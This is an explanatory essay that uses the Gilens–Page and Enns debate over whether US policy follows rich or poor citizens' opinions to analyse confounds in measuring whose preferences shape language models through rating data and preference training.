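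Enns found the original results hard to believe because women are more than half the population and more likely to vote than men. That is a good reason to look for a flaw in the method, but it doesn't show that the corrected slopes are right, and the results for political parties suggest they may not be. Republicans controlled more of the federal government than Democrats did in the years Gilens studied, so one would expect policy to follow Republicans more. Gilens's method gives slopes of 0.60 for Republicans, on proposals that divided them from independents, and 0.10 for Democrats, on proposals that divided them from Republicans. With a group intercept, the slopes are 0.52 and 0.30. After matching, they are 0.31 for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, which would mean that policy followed the weaker party about twice as closely. Enns calls the low figure for Republicans unexpected and suggests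 that the small matched sample might explain it.

### The opposite mistake

Enns also ran simulations in which only one income group had any influence, but matching and the group intercept failed to identify that group.

| True slopes in the simulation | Estimates after matching | Estimates with a group intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Poor 0.164, rich 0.164 | Poor 0.30, rich 0.34 | Poor 0.32, rich 0.31 |
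| Poor 0, rich 0.33 | Poor 0.31, rich 0.32 | Poor 0.31, rich 0.33 |
| Poor 0.33, rich 0 | Poor 0.31, rich 0.31 | Poor 0.33, rich 0.29 |

The rows are nearly identical. A government would appear to respond equally to the rich and the poor whether it listened to both groups, only the rich or only the poor. Gilens's method can fail to detect a group's influence, and the corrected methods can show influence for a group that has none.

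I calculated the last column of the invented table of proposals, the chance of passing, as 10 percent plus half the rich's support. The poor's support plays no part, so the flat combined line correctly describes their influence, and the upward slope within each half of the table reflects coincidental agreement with the rich. The difference between the combined and separate slopes is an example of Simpson's paradox, but deciding which to believe requires knowing why the proposals the rich prefer do better.

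Adding a variable to a regression properly corrects Simpson's paradox when the variable is a confounder, a separate cause that distorts the comparison. The group intercept is an odd choice because it is calculated from the gap between the two groups' support, and so contains information about what the rich want. Among proposals that the rich like more, the rich's support equals the poor's plus some margin, and the two rise almost point for point. In the simulation where only the rich mattered, the poor's slope with a group intercept was 0.31 and the rich's true slope was 0.33, which implies that the fraction in the slope formula is about 0.94. In the uncorrected subset, the fraction is closer to 0.6. The correction removes the distortion from unequal base rates, but it also removes most of the separation between the groups that Gilens created the subset to get.

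Enns concludes that these data can't support a claim either way about particular income groups, parties or sexes, and says explicitly that the reanalysis isn't evidence that policy responds to the poor or the middle class. Citing the article to show that American government responds equally to everyone is the opposite mistake to the one it corrects.

### Whether a joint regression can separate the groups

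These simulations produce false positives because each regression includes only one group's support. In the four-policy example, a regression with both groups recovered the right weights. The next question is whether the same approach works on real data.

The usual worry is collinearity, where the predictors move together so closely that their separate effects are hard to estimate. With two predictors, a correlation of r multiplies the standard errors by 1/√(1 − r²). This factor is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.60, 1.8 at 0.84 (the poor and the rich across all proposals) and 2.9 at 0.94 (the middle and the rich).

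Wider standard errors do not bias an estimate, but Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that collinearity had also biased Gilens and Page's joint regression. In Bashir's simulation, the true slope for average citizens was supposedly about 0.4, yet more than 20 percent of trials returned an estimate close to zero, like the 0.03 that Gilens and Page reported. Gilens reran the code and found that the simulation kept only the roughly 5 percent of generated datasets in which each group's separate relationship with policy resembled the one in the real data. Converting the outcome to a yes or no had already reduced the true slope to 0.30, and the average slope among the datasets that passed the filter was 0.11. Without the conversion or the filter, fewer than 1 percent of estimates were near zero, so Gilens was right that the simulation mostly showed the effect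 of its own filter.

The main difficulty is that collinearity magnifies small errors in measuring what people want. Before any correction for such errors, Gilens and Page's joint regression gave a slope of −0.93 for average citizens and 1.66 for the rich. Both estimates were fairly precise, but Gilens and Page called them implausible because they imply that the government prefers to do what average citizens oppose. Correcting for survey errors that affect both groups alike produced the published slopes of 0.03 and 0.76, but Enns shows that these results depend heavily on the assumed size of those errors.

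The correction hardly changed the sum of the two slopes, which went from 0.73 to 0.79, but it reduced the gap between them from 2.59 to 0.73. When two groups nearly always agree, researchers can estimate their combined weight precisely but not the difference between their weights, which is what they need to decide whom the government follows. The reverse is true when researchers keep only items on which the groups are exactly opposed.

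Some researchers, including Mathisen and colleagues in their European study, have tried to get around this by using the gap between two groups' support as a predictor alongside one group's own support. Enns shows that this is the joint regression in another form. If M is the middle's support, then

c × M + d × (R − M) = (c − d) × M + d × R

The right side of the regression has the same two predictors as an ordinary joint regression, except that the rich's support is expressed as its gap from the middle's. In Gilens's data, one version gives coefficients of 2.40 for the middle's support and 5.17 for the gap, which looks like some response to the middle and more to the rich. When the same regression is written in terms of each group's support, the coefficients are −2.77 for the middle and 5.17 for the rich. The European result is therefore less independent of the collinearity problem than it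 first appears, although it doesn't have the flaw that comes from keeping only the disagreements.

Using the gap as the only predictor is worse, because it forces the two groups' slopes to be equal and opposite. When Enns simulated a government that responded equally to rich and poor, this method produced a statistically significant difference between the two groups in 31 percent of datasets.

As a fallback, Enns stops separating income groups and examines the public as a whole. With every predictor scaled from 0 to 1, Enns estimates a slope of 2.95 for public support and 2.66 for the positions of organized interest groups. This is decent evidence that policy is related to public opinion. But the public's support has a correlation of 0.95 with support among the rich, so a government that listened only to the rich would produce a similar slope.

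### Is the group intercept an advantage for the rich?

The intercept may be the most interesting number in the reanalysis. When the rich supported a proposal more than the poor did, its odds of passing were about 3.3 times as high among proposals with equal support from the poor (a coefficient of 1.18), and about twice as high among proposals with equal support from the rich (0.69).

The rich's influence could account for some or all of the first figure, because among proposals with equal support from the poor, those that the rich like more than the poor do have more support from the rich. It can't explain the second, because that regression already includes the rich's support. The poor's influence can't explain it either. Among proposals with equal support from the rich, those that the rich like more than the poor do have less support from the poor, so any positive influence of the poor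 would make them less likely to pass.

Enns's simulations all used a true intercept of 1.18, but the estimated intercepts differed depending on which group had influence. Changing the true intercept should shift the estimates by about the same amount, so we can work out roughly what true intercept would reproduce the real figures under each assumption about influence.

| Who has influence | True intercept needed | Estimate with the poor's support in the regression | Estimate with the rich's support in the regression |
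|---|---|---|---|
| Only the poor | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| Both equally | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| Only the rich | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Real data | Unknown | 1.18 | 0.69 |

All three assumptions fit the real data about equally well, which again shows that the data don't identify who has influence. But each needs a positive intercept. Even if the government listened only to the rich, something else would also have to favor the proposals that the rich prefer. Survey errors might account for part of this, as they might for the strange negative slopes in the joint regression.

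Robert Erikson, a political scientist whom Enns quotes, suggested in 2015 that "lower-income issues face a more challenging political environment". Politicians might respond equally to rich and poor, while interest groups, the very wealthy, institutional rules or the politicians' own views make it harder to pass the kinds of policy that poorer people prefer. A language model could show the same pattern. Suppose younger raters are keener than older raters for a model to give opinions about films, but less keen for it to give opinions about elections. If a developer trained the model to give opinions about films but not elections, it would take a side more often on the items where younger raters are the keener group, even if the developer had never used ratings from either group.

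If policies are more likely to become law when the rich like them more than others do, Gelman asked Enns, isn't that close to what people had taken from Gilens all along? The methodological criticism seemed right to Gelman, but it didn't seem to change the political conclusion much. Enns replied that this would be a completely different mechanism from the one Gilens and Page described. He said politicians don't have data on the gap between income groups, and if they did, they would presumably look for policies popular with everyone.

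Enns also doubts that the intercept is an advantage. In 1986, 17 percent of the rich and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare spending by $700 million. Because the rich disliked the idea slightly less than the poor did, it belongs to the group of proposals with better odds, but it is hard to see how the rich benefit from a better chance of something that about 83 percent of them didn't want. A 1999 proposal to put $600 billion of the budget surplus into Medicare belongs to the group with worse odds, even though 84 percent of the rich supported it, because support among the poor was higher, at 94 percent.

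These examples show that the intercept doesn't always bring policy closer to what the rich want, but they are less convincing as an argument that the rich have no advantage over the poor. If the Medicare cut passes, about 83 percent of the rich and 94 percent of the poor don't get what they want. If the Medicare funding fails, the figures are 84 and 94 percent. In both cases the tilt produces an outcome that most people in both groups dislike, but more of the poor dislike it. One commenter on Gelman's post said they would simply call this an advantage. I think that is right if "advantage" means that outcomes tend to suit one group better than another. It would still be wrong to call it influence, because the intercept could be just as large if no politician had ever considered what the 90th percentile wanted.

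The people with influence may not appear in the data. Page and Gilens suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires account for much of the influence they attribute to the 90th percentile. Enns argues that the 90th percentile represents the very wealthy poorly, since two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach it. On 66 policy questions in a survey of very wealthy people in the Chicago area, the correlation between their views and the general public's was 0.67. If that figure held across Gilens's proposals, where the middle and the 90th percentile have a correlation of 0.94, the correlation between the 90th percentile and the very wealthy could be at most about 0.88. The group Gilens called affluent would still resemble the middle class more than the very wealthy.

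## Other confounds in legislatures and their counterparts in rating data

A study that used every proposal, not just those that divide the rich from the poor, could still be wrong about whom a government follows. Pollsters measure opinion imperfectly and choose what to ask about, many popular proposals fail, and lobbyists and party leaders have influence of their own. Each of these problems has a counterpart in the ratings used to train language models. Some are easier to solve with models, because a developer can train the same model twice with one thing changed.

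### Measurement errors that groups share

In 2005, Gilens avoided putting the income groups in one regression because the errors in their measured support are correlated. The figures for the poor, the middle and the rich come from the same survey question, so a loaded phrase or a story in that week's news can raise all three at once and make the groups appear to agree more than they do.

Gilens tried to correct for this in his 2012 book. He found 161 sets of questions in which pollsters had asked about much the same policy in different words during the same year. Without shared error, rich and poor people's answers should track each other as closely across two versions of a question as within one version. They tracked each other less closely across versions, and Gilens attributed the whole difference to shared error. He therefore cut the covariance between poor and rich people's support by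 19 percent, between middle-income and rich people's by 17 percent, and between poor and middle-income people's by 14 percent.

These cuts look modest, but the results depend on them. If the support of the middle (M) and the rich (R) has the same variance V and a correlation of r, a joint regression gives

bR − bM = (Cov(outcome, R) − Cov(outcome, M)) / (V × (1 − r))

Cutting the covariance by 17 percent lowers r from 0.94 to 0.78. That raises 1 − r from 0.06 to 0.22, so the difference between the slopes shrinks to just over a quarter of its original size. The table applies this formula, and the matching one for the sum of the slopes, to Gilens and Page's uncorrected estimates. The calculation is rough because it leaves out interest groups.

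| Share of the covariance assumed to be error | Slope for the middle | Slope for the rich |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.93 | 1.66 |
| 5% | −0.35 | 1.10 |
| 10% | −0.12 | 0.89 |
| 17% (Gilens's figure) | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Gilens and Page published slopes of 0.03 and 0.76, close to the 17 percent row. In the supplement to the 2026 article, Enns argues that 17 percent must be too high. In simulations, random sampling error typically accounted for about a fifth of what Gilens had called shared error, but could have accounted for anything from under 1 percent to 79 percent. People may also have changed their minds between surveys, or answered differently because the questions differed. In one pair, one question asked about making privacy violations a crime, and the other asked about penalties that could put companies out of business. Support for the harsher version was 13 to 16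 points lower in every income group.

As the table suggests, a smaller correction would push the middle's slope below zero, which Gilens and Page considered implausible. It wouldn't show that the middle had more influence than they thought. Enns tried 3,744 combinations of smaller corrections in a regression with all three income groups. In 12.0 percent of them, the poor or the middle had a statistically significant positive slope, and another 44.1 percent gave a significant negative one. Correcting for random error instead, using Gilens's estimates of his measures' reliability, reversed the published result, giving slopes of 0.98 for the middle and −0.18 for the rich. Applying both corrections gave −10.02 and 11.14. The slope for interest groups stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 throughout, probably because information about their positions comes from a separate source.

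Rating data have the same weakness, because raters from every group see the same prompt, responses and instructions. If one response is longer and sounds more confident, both groups may prefer it for reasons unrelated to their views on the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues found that wording can greatly affect ratings. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 out of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rephrased version. Among pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7 percent of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points.

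If a phrase moves both groups' ratings in the same direction, the groups share an error, as in Gilens's surveys. If it moves each rater's ratings independently, the error is random and flattens the estimated slopes, especially when each group has few raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure how much of the instability came from each type of error, but they found that demographic and political traits explained little of it. It therefore probably adds noise to comparisons between groups more than it biases them.

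Some ratings may not reflect any opinion. PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot conversations, includes an annotator who gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. Because they selected cases with large differences, this result doesn't show how common such ratings are. Across all near-identical pairs that the same person had rated in PRISM, 20 percent had scores at least 15 points apart.

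### Why gap variables add nothing

Using the gap between two groups' support as a predictor doesn't separate their influence. Alongside one group's support, the gap only rewrites the joint regression, and on its own it doesn't measure the difference between the groups' weights. Suppose that the poor (P) and the rich (R) both have a weight of b. The slope on the gap is then

slope on (R − P) = b × (Var(R) − Var(P)) / Var(R − P)

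When a government responds equally to two groups, the slope on the gap between their support is zero only if both groups' support varies by the same amount. Otherwise, the group whose support varies more appears to have more influence. When Enns simulated a government that responded equally to both groups, each with a true slope of 2.43, the gap's slope averaged −0.94, as if the government favored the poor. The method also failed to recover the true difference when the simulated government favored the rich.

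A study of annotators could easily run into this problem. Groups whose members usually agree have support near 0 or 100 percent on many items, so their support varies more than that of groups with mixed opinions. Suppose the standard deviation of support is 30 points for Democrats and 20 points for rural raters, the correlation between the two groups' support is 0.8, and each group's true weight is 0.25. The slope on the gap would be about 0.37 in favor of Democrats, even though the model gives both groups the same weight.

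### Agenda selection

Pollsters tend to ask about policies that politicians are already discussing. The Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, asks about five to ten issues that Congress is considering or has recently considered. If poor people want a policy that no politician proposes, it probably won't appear in Gilens's data, even as a failure. Suppose ten of their favored policies reach a survey and five of those pass, while another ten never reach a survey or a vote. The data would show a success rate of 50 percent when the true rate was 25 percent. Enns identifies agenda-setting as a stage of politics where influence may be unequal.

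In preference training, the people who choose the prompts and pair the responses set the agenda. If both responses to the question about cameras at a festival are neutral, raters who want a recommendation cannot choose one. Developers may also remove contested items from the agenda later. Ghafouri and colleagues note that current practice is to filter out items with high disagreement or give them less weight, so items on which groups differ may have little effect on the model.

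There is good evidence that widely used preference datasets offer raters little choice between political positions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models first with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses, and then with preference training. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion and recorded how often the answers were supportive, opposed or neutral. They also examined two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and found that the preferred and rejected responses usually took similar positions. Most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style.

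Bhatia and colleagues concluded that training on these datasets changes a model's values only minimally. That is fair for some results. On abortion, training on UltraFeedback with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, raised the share of supportive answers by only 5 points. But on climate change it raised the share by 20 points, and another method raised it by 27. Small differences in position between the responses, or style preferences that happen to favor one position, might add up to a noticeable shift.

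They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. With these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO) changed the models' positions much more. A model may therefore fail to move toward a group only because the group never had a chance to choose the answer it wanted.

PRISM avoids part of this problem because its annotators, who come from 75 countries, wrote their own prompts. But they still chose among responses that language models had written.

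### Status quo bias

In Gilens's first analysis, a proposal that 90 percent of middle-income Americans supported still had slightly less than an even chance of passing. If this bias toward the status quo were equally strong for every proposal, it would mostly lower the constant in the regression and have little effect on the estimates of whose support mattered. It is a more serious confound if it is stronger for the kinds of policy that one group prefers. Enns lists this bias as a possible explanation for the group intercept, the better odds that proposals had when the rich liked them more than the poor did.

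A model's status quo is its behavior before preference training, including any tendency to refuse or stay neutral. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets these defaults. Their WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with an older OpenAI model that tended to give neutral answers. Training on it raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, mostly within the first tenth of training. A second dataset, Alpaca, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 15 points. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape their views on immigration.

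These defaults can survive preference training even when the data offer a clear choice. On the dataset of opposing responses, PPO did not change the share of answers supporting immigration when the preferred responses supported it, and lowered that share by only 2 points when they opposed it. PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, and Bhatia and colleagues got larger changes when they weakened the penalty. DPO strengthened positions the model already tended to take, but moved it only part of the way toward positions it rarely took.

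An experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, shows how a default could be mistaken for a group's influence. They took 200 survey questions to which most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans gave another, then trained 11 versions of a Llama model on different mixtures of these answers. Among the models' answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent across versions.

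Liu and colleagues then trained each version again. A second round of supervised fine-tuning with a roughly even mixture brought every version close to 50 percent. DPO with an even mixture left the versions near where they had started, so one that began by giving Republican answers kept doing so. Someone who saw only the final model might conclude that preference training had favored Republicans. Removing a strong lean with DPO required a clear majority of examples from the opposing party. With some other sequences of training methods, certain versions kept their lean under every mixture they tried.

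### Other actors

Gilens's data include the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Enns separated business groups from mass-membership groups such as unions and found slopes of 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business and 1.11 for the membership groups. Going from the least to the most public support multiplies the odds of a policy passing by about 22, and the same change in business groups' support multiplies them by about 11. The difference between the public and business slopes could be due to chance.

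Business groups may have a lot of influence, but they are easy to separate from the public in these data. The correlation between their positions and public opinion is only −0.07, so leaving them out of the regression should hardly change the public's slope. A model's developer might be much harder to separate from an annotator group. If the people who write a company's guidelines mostly have degrees and live in the same city, their views may resemble those of raters with similar backgrounds. The model could then agree with those raters because it follows the guidelines.

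The text that a model learned from before anyone rated its responses also influences it. Reward models are usually built from language models, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models keep the values of those language models. They had ten leading public reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. They then used word lists from psychology to compare the scores of words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "friends".

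The reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement relatively higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships relatively higher. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words before any preference training.

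To see whether more ratings would remove the difference, they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it but did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

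Suppose one annotator group prefers answers that emphasize family and another prefers answers that emphasize independence. A Gemma reward model might agree more with the family group and a Llama reward model might agree more with the independence group, even if both were trained on the same ratings. Christian and colleagues did not compare their models with annotator groups, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot use. But their controlled runs are strong evidence that the same ratings can produce reward models with different values.

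Models can also acquire values from other models. Liu and colleagues used versions of Llama that leaned toward one of two groups to answer questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge and arithmetic. They then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models leaned in the same relative direction as the models that supplied their training data. When the researchers grouped the results by test, training method, smaller model or demographic attribute, one factor at a time, they found this pattern in every group. The data contained no opinion questions, so an audit that looked only for political content would have missed the source of the difference.

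### Causal direction

A president who campaigns for a bill can make it more popular and also help it pass. Public support will then predict the outcome even if the president would have signed the bill regardless of what the public thought. Gilens partly guarded against this by looking for policy changes in the four years after each survey, so people couldn't have favored a change merely because it had already happened. But a campaign could still have started before the survey.

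Ratings also come before the training that uses them, but similar problems remain. Suppose a company tells its raters to mark down responses that take political sides, and the resulting model stays neutral. The model will match the ratings of young and old raters alike, but both groups were following the company's instructions. Raters may also change their minds because of the responses they read. If an earlier version of a model writes a persuasive case against facial recognition, some raters may adopt that view, and the next version will seem to have learned it from the raters even though it came from the earlier version.

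Evidence that this happens is indirect. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. They suggest that the annotator saw the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other. In a small survey, about 13 percent of participants gave inconsistent scores to content that differed only in superficial wording. These results show that some ratings depend on context, but the experiments didn't test whether a company's instructions or a model's arguments push raters in a particular direction.

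### Groups that stand in for other groups

Gilens's affluent Americans are a poor proxy for the very rich. Enns points out that the political networks of the very rich can require annual donations larger than an affluent family's whole income. Demographic labels in rating data can be poor proxies too. Suppose 70 percent of younger raters and 40 percent of older raters are Democrats, the rest are Republicans, and a developer trains a model on Democrats' ratings alone. On items where every Democrat prefers one response and every Republican prefers the other, the model will agree with 70 percent of younger raters and 40 percent of older raters. It will therefore side with the younger majority every time, although the developer never used anyone's age. Comparing younger Democrats with older Democrats would show that age doesn't explain this pattern, but that requires a record of both party and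 age, and enough raters in each combination.

Studies that examine one attribute at a time can't make this check. Liu and colleagues ran separate experiments for party, education and religion. A model trained on one education group's answers might also have moved toward one of the parties, and its education score alone wouldn't show that.

### What a developer can remove and an auditor cannot

Developers can deal with most of these problems by changing how they collect ratings or by training comparison models. Outside auditors can repeat some of the measurements with their own raters, but they can't change the process that produced the model.

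| Confound | What a developer can do | What an outside auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement error | Repeat some items with new wording and a new order of responses, and estimate the error | Do the same with new raters, but not for the ratings the developer used |
| Gap variables | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Agenda selection | Let each group write prompts, and pair responses that take different positions | Test the model on new prompts, but not find out which choices the original raters lacked |
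| Status quo bias | Compare the model before and after preference training | Make the same comparison only if the earlier version is available |
| Other actors | Keep the base model, guidelines and filters fixed and change only the ratings | Compare finished models, which usually differ in several ways at once |
| Causal direction | Randomly vary the instructions and the responses that raters see | Survey people who never saw the instructions, but not undo their effect on the original ratings |
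| Proxy groups | Record several attributes for each rater | Use whatever attributes the developer has released |

Open models narrow the difference between the two columns. Bhatia and colleagues could measure a model's defaults because they started from public base models and carried out both stages of training themselves. Christian and colleagues could separate the effect of the base model from that of the ratings for the same reason. Someone who can only send questions to a company's chatbot can find out whose views its answers resemble, but not whether the resemblance came from the raters, the guidelines or the original training text.

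Even a developer can't remove the influence of pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. Holding the base model fixed allows a fair test of how much one group's ratings matter for that model. The runs with Llama, Gemma and Qwen suggest that the result may differ for another base model, so a developer who switches base models would have to repeat the test.

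## What preference training does with a divided group of raters

Suppose a developer holds the base model, guidelines and prompts fixed, and the trained model then gives one group's preferred response 96 percent of the time. Whether this is favoritism depends on what training would have produced if it had counted every rater equally. That result can be calculated from the standard mathematics of preference training, and it can be very lopsided.

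### From votes to a reward gap

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the scores of two responses into the chance that a rater will prefer one of them. If the rewards are rA and rB, and d = rA − rB is the gap between them, then

chance of preferring A = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Equal rewards give a chance of 50 percent, and a wider gap moves it toward 0 or 100.

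Training looks for the gap that makes the recorded choices most probable. If a share p of the raters chose A, and q is the chance that the formula gives for a particular d, training maximizes

p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to d is p − q, so the maximum is where q equals p. Solving for the gap gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 60 percent of raters belong to one group and 40 percent to another. Members of the larger group prefer A with probability 0.9, and members of the smaller group with probability 0.1. Pooled support for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the reward gap is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Separate reward models for the two groups would have gaps of 2.20 and −2.20.

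Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove the general result that an unrestricted reward model reproduces the pooled vote share on the pairs it was trained on. They describe this as equivalent to majority voting, but the reward model in the example still predicts that 42 percent of choices will go to B. The minority loses most of its share in the next step.

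### From a reward gap to the model's outputs

The standard objective for adjusting the language model is to maximize

average reward − w × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and w is the penalty weight. With two possible responses, the best solution is

log odds of A after training = log odds of A before training + d / w

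A neutral starting model gives A and B equally often, so its log odds are 0. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training divides the modest lead for A by 0.1, making it ten times larger. The log odds after training are about 3.2, so the model gives A 96 percent of the time.

| Share of A before training | After training, w = 1 | After training, w = 0.5 | After training, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 66% | 96% |
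| 10% | 13% | 17% | 74% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 20% |

In this calculation, one more vote for A raises pooled support by the same amount whichever group it comes from. The smaller group therefore also influences the result. If its support for A fell from 10 percent to zero, the trained model would give A 83 percent of the time instead of 96. If the larger group's support fell by the same ten points instead, the model would give A 69 percent of the time. In log odds, the second change is about one and a half times the first, in line with the group sizes.

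An audit therefore needs this result as its baseline. If raters are treated equally, the larger group's win share on items like this one will be 100 percent when the auditor looks at the model's most frequent response, and 96 percent when the auditor counts individual outputs. A share of 96 percent isn't evidence that the model is biased toward the larger group or that the smaller group was ignored. If the developer had discarded the smaller group's ratings, the model would have given A almost every time.

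The result also depends on which model is measured. The reward model's 58 percent is 32 points from the larger group's support and 48 points from the smaller group's. The language model's 96 percent is 6 points from the larger group's support and 86 points from the smaller group's. An auditor who measured only the reward model would greatly underestimate how one-sided the language model is.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With their version of the objective, outputs match the reward model's preferences when w is 1 and the starting model is neutral, but starting models are seldom neutral. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model's relative probabilities for the two were often close to 0 or 1, perhaps because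 longer texts have much lower probabilities. Cases like the one in the bottom row of the table are therefore not unusual.

They replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied outputs, and applied it only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. With w at 1, this reduced their measure of mismatch by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

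A model shouldn't necessarily match the vote share, though. If users resemble the raters and each sees one response, a model that gives A 58 percent of the time will give users the response they prefer about 51 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for the model that gives A 96 percent of the time. Matching the vote share produces the minority's preferred response more often but satisfies slightly fewer people.

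### Three or more responses and the Borda count

With more than two responses, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all the vote shares. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that training instead ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers a response to one of the alternatives. The proof covers ratings that depend on hidden context, their term for anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. It assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response its own score.

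The proof extends the argument for two responses. Training adjusts each response's reward until its average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average win rate. Raising a response's reward increases its predicted chance against every opponent, so a response that wins more often on average must end up with a higher reward.

This ranking can differ from both majority rule and average welfare. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. The table adds invented utilities, which measure how much each person likes each color.

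| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of two people | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Utility for each of the other three | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Average utility | 5.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Pairwise votes won | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two and has the highest average utility. But red has the highest Borda count, because all five people prefer it to green. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives red a reward about 0.31 higher than blue's, so it predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when 40 percent do. With a neutral starting model and a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model would answer "red" about 95 percent of the time.

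The result depends on green, although nobody ranks it first. If the developer samples red and blue equally often for comparison, red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. They stress that more data would not help. Near-duplicates can have a similar effect, according to Halpern and colleagues, which is a problem because language models readily produce many paraphrases of one answer. The choice of responses, which the previous section treated as a form of agenda-setting, can thus change the outcome even when every rater's opinion stays the same.

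The result also depends on how developers prepare the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that training on each pair's majority verdict amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. Under this rule, blue comes first. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If blue's three supporters pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win under the Borda count too.

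Even with two responses, votes can conflict with average welfare because they don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most raters would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This helps the majority slightly but hurts poorer students a great deal. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. They also found that the Borda ranking matches the average-utility ranking if individual deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response.

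The Borda count can also favor a compromise. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. If every rater always chose the summary they liked more, medium would win two-thirds of its comparisons with each alternative, and a model trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 would produce it more than 99 percent of the time. An auditor might mistakenly conclude that the model follows the third group, which is no larger than the others and has the weakest preference. The effect depends heavily on how consistently raters choose. With the noisier choices that Shirali and colleagues assume, medium wins only 50.3 percent of its comparisons, and the trained model would produce it about 36 percent of the time.

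### How much the later theory changes

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility this kind of training can lose. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β describes how reliably raters choose the response they value more. At β = 5, a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3 percent of the time.

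If each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, or 2.5 in this case. RLHF's distortion is at least about β when there is no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimization is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for outputs that do well in head-to-head votes against any other policy, achieves the minimum of about β/2.

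The exponential result now looks less alarming because *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces it to a mismatch between the responses that raters compared and the responses that the starting model tends to give. When the two distributions are the same, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. All of these are worst-case bounds, so they don't measure how much utility a typical chatbot loses. They also don't protect minorities, since Nash learning without a penalty would give response A every time in the 60/40 example.

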